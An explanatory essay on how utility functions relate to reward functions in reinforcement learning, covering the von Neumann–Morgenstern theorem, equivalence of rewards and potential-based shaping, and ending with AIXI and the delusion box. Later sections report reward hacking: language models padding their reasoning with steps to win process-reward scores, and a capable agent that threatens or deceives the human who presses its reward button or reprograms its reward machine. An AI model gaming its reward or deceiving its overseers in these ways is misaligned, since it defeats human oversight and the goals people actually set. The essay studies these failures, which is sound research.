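# Utility functions and reward functions: how far they are equivalent, and what that means for reinforcement learning

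## Utility functions, reward functions and policies

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, represents what an agent wants with a utility function. This function assigns one number to each whole outcome, and the expected value of that number (its average, weighted by probability) ranks the agent's options. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, instead uses a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The program's task is to maximise the expected total of these numbers over time.

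A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, while a reward function assigns numbers along the way. In chess, a utility function over games could assign 1 to a win and 0 to anything else. A reward function that gives a point for every captured piece doesn't match it, because it rewards a player for taking a pawn even when that leads to checkmate. A reward function that gives a single point for the winning move favors the same play as the utility function (exactly the same if later rewards aren't discounted). So some reward functions match a given utility function and others don't, and saying which ones do in general requires a definition of "match".

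### Where utility numbers come from

Someone who ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff as holiday destinations can record that ranking with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, or with 0, 1 and 100. Neither set can be used to judge gambles, because averages are meaningful only if the distances between the numbers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two fifty-fifty gambles, one over prizes numbered 2 and 4 and the other over prizes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but increases the second gamble's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

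John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get the distances. They stated four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to outcomes with known probabilities.

Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) distinguish indifference from having no view. An agent that likes an apple and a banana equally satisfies the axiom, but an agent that cannot compare justice with mercy does not. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. The usual argument for it is that an agent with such preferences would swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, ending up with what it started with but less money.

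Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, never changes which of them is better. For example, if an agent prefers an apple to a banana, it must also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

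By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. The example of the three cities is enough to show how the proof constructs this function.

1. Set the ends of the scale: u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. By continuity, some chance of Cardiff against Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. Say the traveller's break-even chance is 3/4. Then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.
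2. By independence, the traveller can swap Bangkok for that 3/4 lottery wherever Bangkok appears. A lottery with a 40% chance of Bangkok and a 60% chance of Amsterdam turns into a 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The expected utility of the original lottery is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.30, the same number.
3. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff against Amsterdam, and the traveller takes whichever lottery reduces to the bigger chance. The 30% lottery therefore beats a plain 25% chance of Cardiff, and the expected utilities, 0.30 and 0.25, agree.

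The values at the two ends of the scale were arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4, which is three quarters of the way between them, and the new function is 4u + 1. Any function v whose expected value ranks the traveller's lotteries must satisfy v(Bangkok) = ¾·v(Cardiff) + ¼·v(Amsterdam), so the two end values determine the rest. Utility is therefore unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. If u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. This makes "Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff" a meaningful statement, but "zero utility" and "twice the utility" have no meaning on their own.

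Both of the technical-looking axioms have critics. The Allais paradox, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, challenges independence. In the Encyclopedia's version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 100-ticket lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The same people often prefer a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34. With u($0) set to 0, the first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500) and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

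Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is death, because it implies that some small enough chance of dying is worth accepting for $10. People who say they would refuse any such chance still cross the road to pick up a $10 note. That is a decent reply, though perhaps not a decisive one for a designer who wants safety to come before everything else. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner about agents that drop continuity and keep the other axioms. Such an agent still maximises expected utility, but its utility is a list of numbers, which it compares entry by entry, the way a dictionary orders words.

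The theorem takes outcomes as given. An outcome could be a holiday, a finished chess game or the whole future of the world. As Shakerinava and colleagues remark, classical utility theory typically assigns a number only to the final outcome, and it doesn't include numbers that an agent collects along the way.

### Numbers along the way

Reinforcement learning usually sets its problems as Markov decision processes. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use, such a process consists of:

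- a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions;
- for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state;
- probabilities for the starting state;
- a reward function, which gives a number to each step (state, action, next state);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state or, more generally, after each history (the sequence of actions and observations so far).

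This example is small enough to compute by hand. A prospecting robot starts in a valley. If it digs there, it gets a reward of 2 and the episode ends. If it climbs, it gets a reward of −1 for the effort, then reaches a ridge with probability 0.8 or slips with probability 0.2. Slipping ends the episode. On the ridge, it can drill for a reward of 10 or scan the rock for a reward of 4. Either action ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

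The return of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The robot has four possible complete histories. Digging gives a return of 2, climbing and slipping gives −1, climbing and then drilling gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and climbing and then scanning gives −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6.

The value of a policy is its expected return from a given point. In the valley, the policy of always climbing and always drilling has a value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.2. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin in the valley to choose between digging and climbing, and always drills on the ridge, the policy's value in the valley is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6.2 = 4.1.

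The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average from the same point. For the coin-tossing robot, climbing has an advantage of 6.2 − 4.1 = 2.1, and digging has an advantage of 2 − 4.1 = −2.1. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities.

The robot's episodes end after at most two steps. If an episode never ends, discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Skalse and colleagues fit episodes that end into the same framework by using a terminal state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0.

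The reward function also differs from the reward signal, which is the number that reaches the agent or its training process. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between a signal that the agent can compute from its own observations and one that an outside observer supplies. In both cases the signal can differ from what the reward function specifies, as a thermometer reading can differ from the temperature.

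### What each function takes as input

Suppose two paths lead up to the robot's ridge, and some of the ore there is fool's gold, which the robot's sensors cannot distinguish from real gold.

| Function | Input | Two cases that can get different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function over worlds | Everything that is the case, observed or not | Drilling real gold; drilling fool's gold |
| Utility function over histories | The complete sequence of actions and observations | Drilling after the north path; drilling after the south path |
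| History-based reward | The current step and everything before it | The same two, at the moment of drilling |
| Markov reward | The current step only | Drilling; scanning |

A world here includes the agent, so it determines one complete history, though many worlds can share the same history. A utility function over worlds can therefore assign different utilities to two situations that look identical to the agent. The agent's policy depends only on the history, so it can't distinguish these situations, and the best the agent can do is weight the worlds by their probability given its observations.

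A utility function over whole histories can depend on how an agent reached its current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with whole histories as the outcomes, and the four axioms allow any ranking of those histories. In the paper's example, two routes lead to the same state, where the agent has two options. The agent may prefer a different option depending on which route it took, so it has to remember its route to act on its preferences. A Markov reward cannot represent these preferences because it gives each step out of the shared state the same number whichever way the agent arrived.

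The severity of that restriction depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state on the ridge records the path the robot took, a Markov reward can depend on the path too, but the number of states grows quickly. An agent with two actions and ten steps has 1,024 possible sequences of actions, and a state that records everything has to distinguish them all. Bowling and colleagues add that a history-based reward in general requires complete memory of the past, and may therefore be beyond what a bounded agent or observer can compute. Much of the disagreement over whether rewards can express every goal is about which row of the table "reward" refers to.

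### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Two reward functions, or a reward function and a utility function, are equivalent in the weakest sense if they have the same optimal policies. Potential-based shaping, a 1999 technique for adding terms to a reward, is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged. This weak equivalence is enough for someone who will find an optimal policy and use it.

It says nothing about the other policies. Change one number in the robot's reward, so that digging pays 1 instead of 2:

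| Policy | Value when digging pays 2 | Value when digging pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, then drill | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Dig | 2 | 1 |
| Climb, then scan | 1.88 | 1.88 |

Climbing and drilling is best in both columns, but the order of digging and scanning is reversed. If the robot never learns to drill, its best remaining option depends on which reward is used. Skalse and colleagues raise this concern because, in practice, a learning algorithm often isn't guaranteed to find a best policy. They suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by value.

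Ordering all policies the same way is therefore a stronger kind of equivalence than sharing the best policies. Giving every history the same return up to scale and constant is stronger still. This means that, for some positive a and some b, one function's number for a complete history is always a times the other's, plus b. For example, a utility function that gives 40 to digging, 10 to slipping, 100 to climbing and drilling, and 46 to climbing and scanning is equivalent in this sense to the robot's original reward, because each number is ten times the return plus 20. The same relation holds for averages. The policy of climbing and drilling has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82, which is 10 × 6.2 + 20. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can't change the order of policies, so equivalence of returns guarantees the same policy ordering, which guarantees the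 same best policies.

The converse fails here as well. Suppose we keep the original reward except that climbing, instead of always giving −1, gives −2 when the robot reaches the ridge and +3 when it slips. The expected reward of climbing is still 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1, so every policy keeps its exact value and the ordering of policies is unchanged. (Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S'-redistribution, where S' is the next state.) But the ordering of histories by return does change, because a slip used to return −1, the worst of the four histories, and now returns 3, which is more than digging.

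Both reward functions can rank all policies the same way because the robot's policies produce so few of the possible lotteries over histories. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences over all such lotteries would determine the returns up to positive scaling and an added constant. But no policy makes the robot slip for certain. Slips and safe arrivals always occur in a ratio of one to four, so the policy ordering depends only on the weighted average of their returns and doesn't determine the return for a slip alone.

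The agreement therefore depends on the probabilities. If half of the climbs fail instead of a fifth, digging (2) beats climbing and scanning (−1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.8) under the original reward. Under the redistributed reward, climbing now earns 0.5 on average, so climbing and scanning (0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3) beats digging. By contrast, two functions that agree on every history up to scale and an added constant rank policies the same way whatever the probabilities.

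## 1999: changes to a reward that leave the best policy unchanged

A program that learns by trial and error learns slowly when rewards are rare. If the only reward comes at the end of a long journey, the program must reach the end by chance before it has anything to learn from. Designers therefore often add small rewards for apparent progress, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards can lead the program to learn the wrong behavior.

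Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and steer it towards a goal at the same time. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. It ended up riding in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and not punished for the rest.

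Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known "bugs" of this kind to the form of the added rewards, and worked out which form avoids them. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on that paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem and the repair with a short track. Every move along the track gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move forward, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. The agent then gains 1 each time it moves forward and back, so by repeating this long enough it can collect more than the reward for reaching the goal.

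The designer can fix this by penalizing moves back. Suppose the designer numbers the four places on the track 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in number to the agent's reward for each move. A move forward still adds 3, but a move back now subtracts 3, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### The theorem

The numbers on the track are an example of a potential, written Φ, which is any function that gives a number to each state. Potential-based shaping adds this term to the reward of each step:

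γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

By the theorem of Ng and colleagues, adding it never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the potential and whatever the transition probabilities. (Neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number, as with utilities.)

The shortest proof adds up the shaping terms along one history. Take a history that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its three shaping terms, each discounted for its delay, are:

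1. γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
2. γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
3. γ² × (γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

In the sum, γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the remainder is γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As T grows, γ^T shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. The shaped return of an endless history is therefore its original return minus Φ(s₀).

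The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the change in reward lowers every policy's value from a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). This preserves the ordering of all policies, while the theorem guarantees only that the optimal policies stay optimal. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent at A can go straight to the goal for a reward of 8, or go to B for 0 and then to the goal for 10. The original returns are 8 and 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the route through B is better. Let Φ(A) = 4, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(goal) = 0.

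| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to goal | 8 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 4 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 | 5 |
| B to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

The direct route now returns 4, and the route through B returns 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5. Both have dropped by 4, which is Φ(A).

The immediate rewards have changed much more than the returns. Originally, the first step towards B gave a reward of 0 and the direct route gave 8, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would have chosen wrongly. After shaping, the rewards are 5 and 4, so the same agent would choose correctly. This happens because the potential at B is 10, which is exactly what the agent can get from B onwards. If Φ is set to the best achievable value in every state (so Φ(A) = 9), the best route gives a reward of 0 at every step and the direct route gives −1 immediately, so the agent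 is penalised as soon as it makes a mistake. Nobody knows those values in advance, but a rough guess at them is a natural choice of potential.

With a single starting state, shaping changes every history's return by the same constant, which is the strongest kind of equivalence between two rewards. With several starting states, the change can depend on where the history starts. If episodes begin in A or B at random, shaping lowers the return of the trip from B to the goal from 10 to 0 and the return of the direct trip from A from 8 to 4, so the trip from A now ranks higher. The policies still keep their order, because a policy can't affect where an episode starts.

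### Loops

We now let the agent also go from B back to A, for a reward of 0, and compare the shaping above with a plain bonus of 3 for each entry to B.

| Behaviour from A | Original return | With the plain bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Through B to the goal | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 15.8 | −4 |

Under the plain bonus, the looping agent gets 3 on every second step, for a discounted total of 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8. Finishing through B gives only 3 + 9 = 12, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Under potential-based shaping, going from A to B gives 5 and going back gives 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −6.4. A lap is therefore worth 5 − 0.9 × 6.4 = −0.76, and endless laps add up to −0.76 / 0.19 = −4. This is the same shift of −Φ(A) as for the other two behaviours.

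A loop can earn shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so the claim people sometimes make that it earns none is too strong. If Φ(A) were −4, a lap from A back to A would earn a shaping reward of +0.76. The agent still gains nothing by looping, because the discounted shaping rewards from endless laps add up to +4, the same total as for every other behaviour from A.

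### Why no other bonus is always safe

Plain bonuses don't always do harm. A bonus of 2 for each entry to B leaves the best policy in the example as it was, because looping forever earns about 10.5 and finishing through B earns 11. But suppose the direct route to the goal paid 10 instead of 8. It would then be the better route, 10 against 9, and the same bonus of 2 would wrongly favour B, 11 against 10. No loop is involved this time. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* makes a similar observation about bonuses for reaching a milestone: paying one only once stops the agent from collecting it again and again, but can still change which course it prefers. (*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) is about reward functions that language models write.)

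Ng and colleagues proved that every addition other than a potential difference changes the optimal policies for some task. To see roughly why, suppose a designer has an added term F that leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every task.

1. Take a world where the agent can choose its next state at every step and where the task itself pays nothing. Every policy is optimal there.
2. Adding F must leave all of them optimal. So every endless route from a given state s has to collect the same discounted total of F. Call that total −Φ(s).
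3. A route that starts by going from s to s' collects F for this first step and then γ times the total from s'. Hence −Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s').
4. Rearranging gives F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping.

The plain bonus fails at the second line, since the route through B collects 3 and the direct route collects nothing.

The proof assumes that the designer wants the addition to be safe in every possible world. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that potential differences are still the only safe addition when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible and wants safety only in worlds where those moves can't happen. This result requires that, wherever two next states are possible, the agent might have a separate action leading to each.

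Someone who knows the transition probabilities exactly can change the reward in more ways without changing the best policy. The S'-redistribution of the prospecting robot's climbing reward left every policy's value unchanged for one set of probabilities but not for another, and work from 2022 to 2024 gives the complete list of changes that preserve the ordering of policies. As Bahrpeyma stresses, the necessity half of the theorem means only that bonuses that aren't potential-based come with no guarantee for all transition probabilities, and it doesn't rule out other useful bonuses.

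*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) extended both halves of the result to several players. Each player may have its own potential, and the shaping leaves the game's Nash equilibria (the combinations of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own policy) unchanged.

### Endings, bounds and time limits

Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change how it ranks options, but adding a constant to the reward of every step can change which policy is best. This can happen even though the change fits the formula for potential-based shaping: if every state has the potential 20, the reward of each step changes by 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. In the example with A and B, this reverses the order of the two routes: the direct route now returns 8 − 2 = 6, and the route through B returns −2 + 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 5.2.

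The theorem still holds here, but it assumes that the agent stays at the goal forever. There the agent would keep losing 2 per step, a discounted total of 20 from the moment of arrival. With this loss included, the direct route returns 6 − 0.9 × 20 = −12 and the route through B returns 5.2 − 0.81 × 20 = −11, which are 8 and 9 each reduced by 20. In practice, the episode ends at the goal, and the direct route avoids a larger discounted loss because it arrives sooner. The standard remedy is to set Φ to 0 in every terminal state, so that no loss would remain after arrival. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ and notes that it isn't part of the 1999 theorem, which covers tasks that continue forever.

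If training cuts an episode off after H steps, the term γ^H·Φ(s_H) also stays in the return. The last state depends on the policy, so the shaped task isn't quite the same as the original. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes this bias. With γ = 0.9, about 35% of the last potential remains in the return when the cut-off is at 10 steps, but only 0.5% when it is at 50.

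For endless histories, the potential has to be bounded. For example, suppose a corridor has cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, every reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and Φ(n) = (10/9)ⁿ. An agent that walks right forever gets a shaping term of 0 at each step, because the potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks it. An agent that stands still in cell 0 gets −0.1 at each step, for a discounted total of −1. Shaping therefore makes walking right better than standing still, although the two are equally good in the original task.

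For the undiscounted case (γ = 1), Klassen lists three conditions: there is an absorbing end state with potential 0, the agent receives no further reward there, and every policy is guaranteed to reach it eventually.

The cancelling proof otherwise requires only that the number subtracted on leaving a state is the number added on arriving there. The potential may therefore change over time, as Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012, if each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives. The potential may also depend on the whole history of visited states. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses such a potential to reward the completion of subgoals in order.

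A potential that depends on the action is riskier because it can shift the values of two actions in the same state by different amounts, which may change which one looks better. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a designer who uses such potentials has to remove them from the final value estimates to restore the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

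### The grid-world experiments

Ng and colleagues tried potentials on two small navigation tasks, whose design Klassen describes. In one, the agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of -1 and there is no discounting, so the value of a cell is minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

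An agent that always heads for the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step. Ng and colleagues therefore estimated each cell's value as −(distance to the goal) / 0.8, counting distance in horizontal and vertical moves, and used this estimate as the potential. A cell 8 moves away has a potential of −10. A step towards the goal earns 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 and a step away earns −1.25 − 1 = −2.25, so the agent gets useful feedback from its first move. Ng and colleagues compared learning with no shaping, with this potential, and with half of it.

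In the other task the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state recorded which flags the agent had. The potential was −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, an agent with no flags has a potential of −36, and each flag raises it by 8. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned potential.

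Ng and colleagues halved the potential to see what happens when the guess is poor. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) report in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that Ng and colleagues held that shaping can still be useful when the potential is very different from the true values. However, the grid had no walls, so the distance in the formula was also the length of the shortest path, and even the halved potential always favored moves toward the goal.

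### What shaping changes during learning

Shaping can affect learning even though it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for Q-learning, shaping has exactly the same effect as a particular choice of initial Q-values. Q-learning keeps a table of these values, which are estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. After each step, it moves the old estimate part of the way toward the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

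Wiewiora considered two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping terms, while the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for each state s. Suppose that both tables of Q-values have changed by equal amounts so far. At the next step, the shaping term adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first learner's update error. The second learner's error includes the same amount because its starting Q-values contribute γΦ(s') for the next state and −Φ(s) for the current one. The two errors are therefore equal, and the tables again change by equal amounts. Since neither table has changed at the start, the changes remain equal at every step.

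One step in the example with A and B shows this. Suppose each learner moves its estimate halfway to its target and the agent goes from A to B.

- The shaped learner starts with zeros and receives 5. Its error is 5 and its estimate for this action goes from 0 to 2.5.
- The unshaped learner starts with 4 for each action in A and 10 for each action in B, and receives 0. Its error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, and its estimate goes from 4 to 6.5.

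Both learners now rate going to B 2.5 higher than going straight to the goal. A learner with neither shaping nor raised starting values would have learned nothing from this step. The tables still differ by Φ(A) = 4, but that doesn't affect behaviour if the agent chooses actions by the differences between Q-values, as it does under almost all the usual rules. For small tasks, Wiewiora advised skipping the shaping and putting the potential into the starting table.

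His result also implies that a badly chosen potential can slow learning. When a learner has to find a goal, Q-values that start too low can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions. Suppose the designer wrongly sets Φ(B) = −10. The route through B still returns 5, because its rewards are now −13 and then 20. But a learner that has taken only the first step has seen only the −13, and may take a long time to try B again.

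Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to learners that use neural networks instead of a table. Many of these learners use advantages rather than Q-values, and shaping leaves exact advantages unchanged. It lowers the value of each action in a state s by Φ(s) and lowers the policy's average value from s by the same amount, so the difference between them, which is the advantage, stays the same. For example, an agent that chooses its action in A by tossing a fair coin has original action values of 8 and 9 and an average of 8.5. Shaping lowers these to 4, 5 and 4.5, so the advantages are still −0.5 and +0.5.

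So an algorithm that used the exact advantages would learn identically with and without shaping. Real algorithms estimate the advantages from a limited number of episodes. Shaping can therefore affect learning only through errors in these estimates, the exploration that results from them, and training that stops before these effects have disappeared.

### A test with a current algorithm

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how large these differences can be in 160 training runs, using preregistered comparisons. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes actions with positive estimated advantage more likely. The agent saw only a small area around itself and had to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line of wall or lava with a single opening. One group received no shaping. Two others received shaping based on a potential, which was minus the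 straight-line distance to the goal for one group and minus the length of the shortest open path for the other. A fourth group received a bonus for getting closer in a straight line but no penalty for moving away, as in the bicycle example.

These are the averages over ten runs each on the lava task, with a view of 7 × 7 cells:

| Added reward | Success over the whole training (0 to 1) | Early episodes that ended in lava |
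|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 28.9% |
| Plain bonus | 0.00 | 7.7% |

None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned either task. Their agents looped until time ran out and collected about 11 in bonuses per episode, compared with 2 to 2.5 from the straight-line potential. Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged, apart from a small remainder at the time limit, but only the shortest-path potential did better than no shaping on the lava task. The evidence for that improvement was borderline with the 7 × 7 view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with a 5 × 5 view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to success on that task.

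It did affect safety. Both potentials are −1 at the start and rise towards the goal, and both must be 0 in terminal states, which include lava. Halfway along the path, an agent that steps into lava therefore gets an immediate +0.5 from the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal gets about +0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping terms add up to +1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the better policy. But an agent that is still moving almost at random hasn't yet learned about the later terms in that sum. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the formula to predict the extra deaths, although they class the measurement as exploratory.

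PPO computes its advantage estimates using a critic, a network that estimates the value of the current situation. If the critic's estimate were always lower by exactly Φ(s), the shaping terms would cancel out of the advantage estimates and shaping would have no effect. Here the critic has to learn that shift from a view of a few cells, but Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map. This may be why the shortest-path potential sometimes made learning worse. With that potential, 3 of 10 runs on the wall task with the 5 × 5 view never learned, whereas all 10 runs without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for each step, even for standing still. But when they added 1 to the potential to reverse its sign, 2 of 10 runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown. These results come from two small tasks and one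 configuration of PPO, which also rescaled the rewards, so I wouldn't assume the effect sizes generalize. Still, a single run that never learns is enough to show that leaving the optimal policy unchanged doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### Shaping in the training of language models

The same problem occurs when language models are trained to reason. Rewards for the final answer are rare, so some developers add a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that a language model can earn high scores by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, much as the bicycle earned rewards by circling. In the training runs described in *Stop Summation* (2025), adding up the step scores made the model produce more "thinking" steps, which scored well, and fewer steps toward solving the problem.

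A safer way to reward individual words is to divide up the reward for the complete answer. Suppose a three-word answer receives a reward of 1 at the end. A designer can instead give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the three words, and with γ = 1 this is potential-based shaping. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.2 after one word, 0.7 after two and 0 once the answer is complete, so the last word receives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The total is still 1. *SCAR* (2025) describes an earlier method, Attention-Based Credit, that takes the shares from the reward model's attention weights and uses potential-based shaping to keep the optimal policy unchanged. *SCAR* instead sets the shares with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among contributors. It reports faster learning and higher final rewards on three language tasks than either Attention-Based Credit or a single reward at the end.

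In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the potential difference for a different purpose, to score individual actions within an attempt. They train language-model agents on household tasks in a text world and on web shopping, where the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, for success or failure. Sensible and useless actions in a failed attempt therefore get the same blame. To separate them, they let the agent try each task several times and set the potential of a situation to the average return of the attempts that passed through it. If attempts in which the agent faced a closed cabinet averaged 0.5, and attempts in which it opened the cabinet averaged 0.8, opening it scores +0.3, even in an attempt that later failed.

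Adding such differences to the reward would not change the exact advantages. Zheng and colleagues instead rescale the differences and mix them directly into the advantages, with more weight on tasks where few attempts succeed. They report strong results against comparable methods, but state explicitly that the 1999 guarantee of an unchanged best policy does not apply to this use of potentials.

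## 2000 to 2012: rewards received against utilities over the world

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how a designer can change a reward function without changing the best policy. They assumed that the agent receives the rewards the function specifies. From 2000, other researchers considered agents capable enough to interfere with the reward signal, and several proposed replacing the signal with a utility function.

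### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) described AIXI, an idealised agent for any environment that a computer program could simulate. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, part of which is a reward.

AIXI treats every program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about its environment. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which favours simple explanations. AIXI drops a program as soon as its output disagrees with the history. It then chooses the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, up to some horizon.

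Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 3 bits long and one 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Going left would bring a total reward of 3 if the short program is correct and 10 if the long one is. Going right would bring 4 in either case. AIXI goes left because the expected total reward is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, which is more than 4.

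No computer can run AIXI, because its calculation ranges over all programs and no algorithm can complete it. Hutter called this the model's major drawback. AIXI is still useful as a limiting case, because a failure that remains in an ideal learner isn't due to a lack of intelligence.

One such failure arises because AIXI "tries to maximize its total future reward", as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) puts it, and that reward is a number in its own input. Anja Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), gives the example of an agent rewarded whenever a man called Bob presses a button. The designer hopes that the agent will further Bob's goals, but a sufficiently capable agent could also threaten Bob, deceive him, or get someone else to take his place. If a machine calculates the reward instead, the agent may be able to reprogram the machine. According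 to a LessWrong entry (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

People often call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected to eat because they could stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire.

### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), turned the worry into a model. They split the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the real world, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent. Each step goes as follows:

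1. The agent sends out an ordinary action and a program for the box.
2. The inner environment responds to the action with an observation.
3. The box runs the agent's program on this observation and passes the result to the agent.

At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that are all built like AIXI and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

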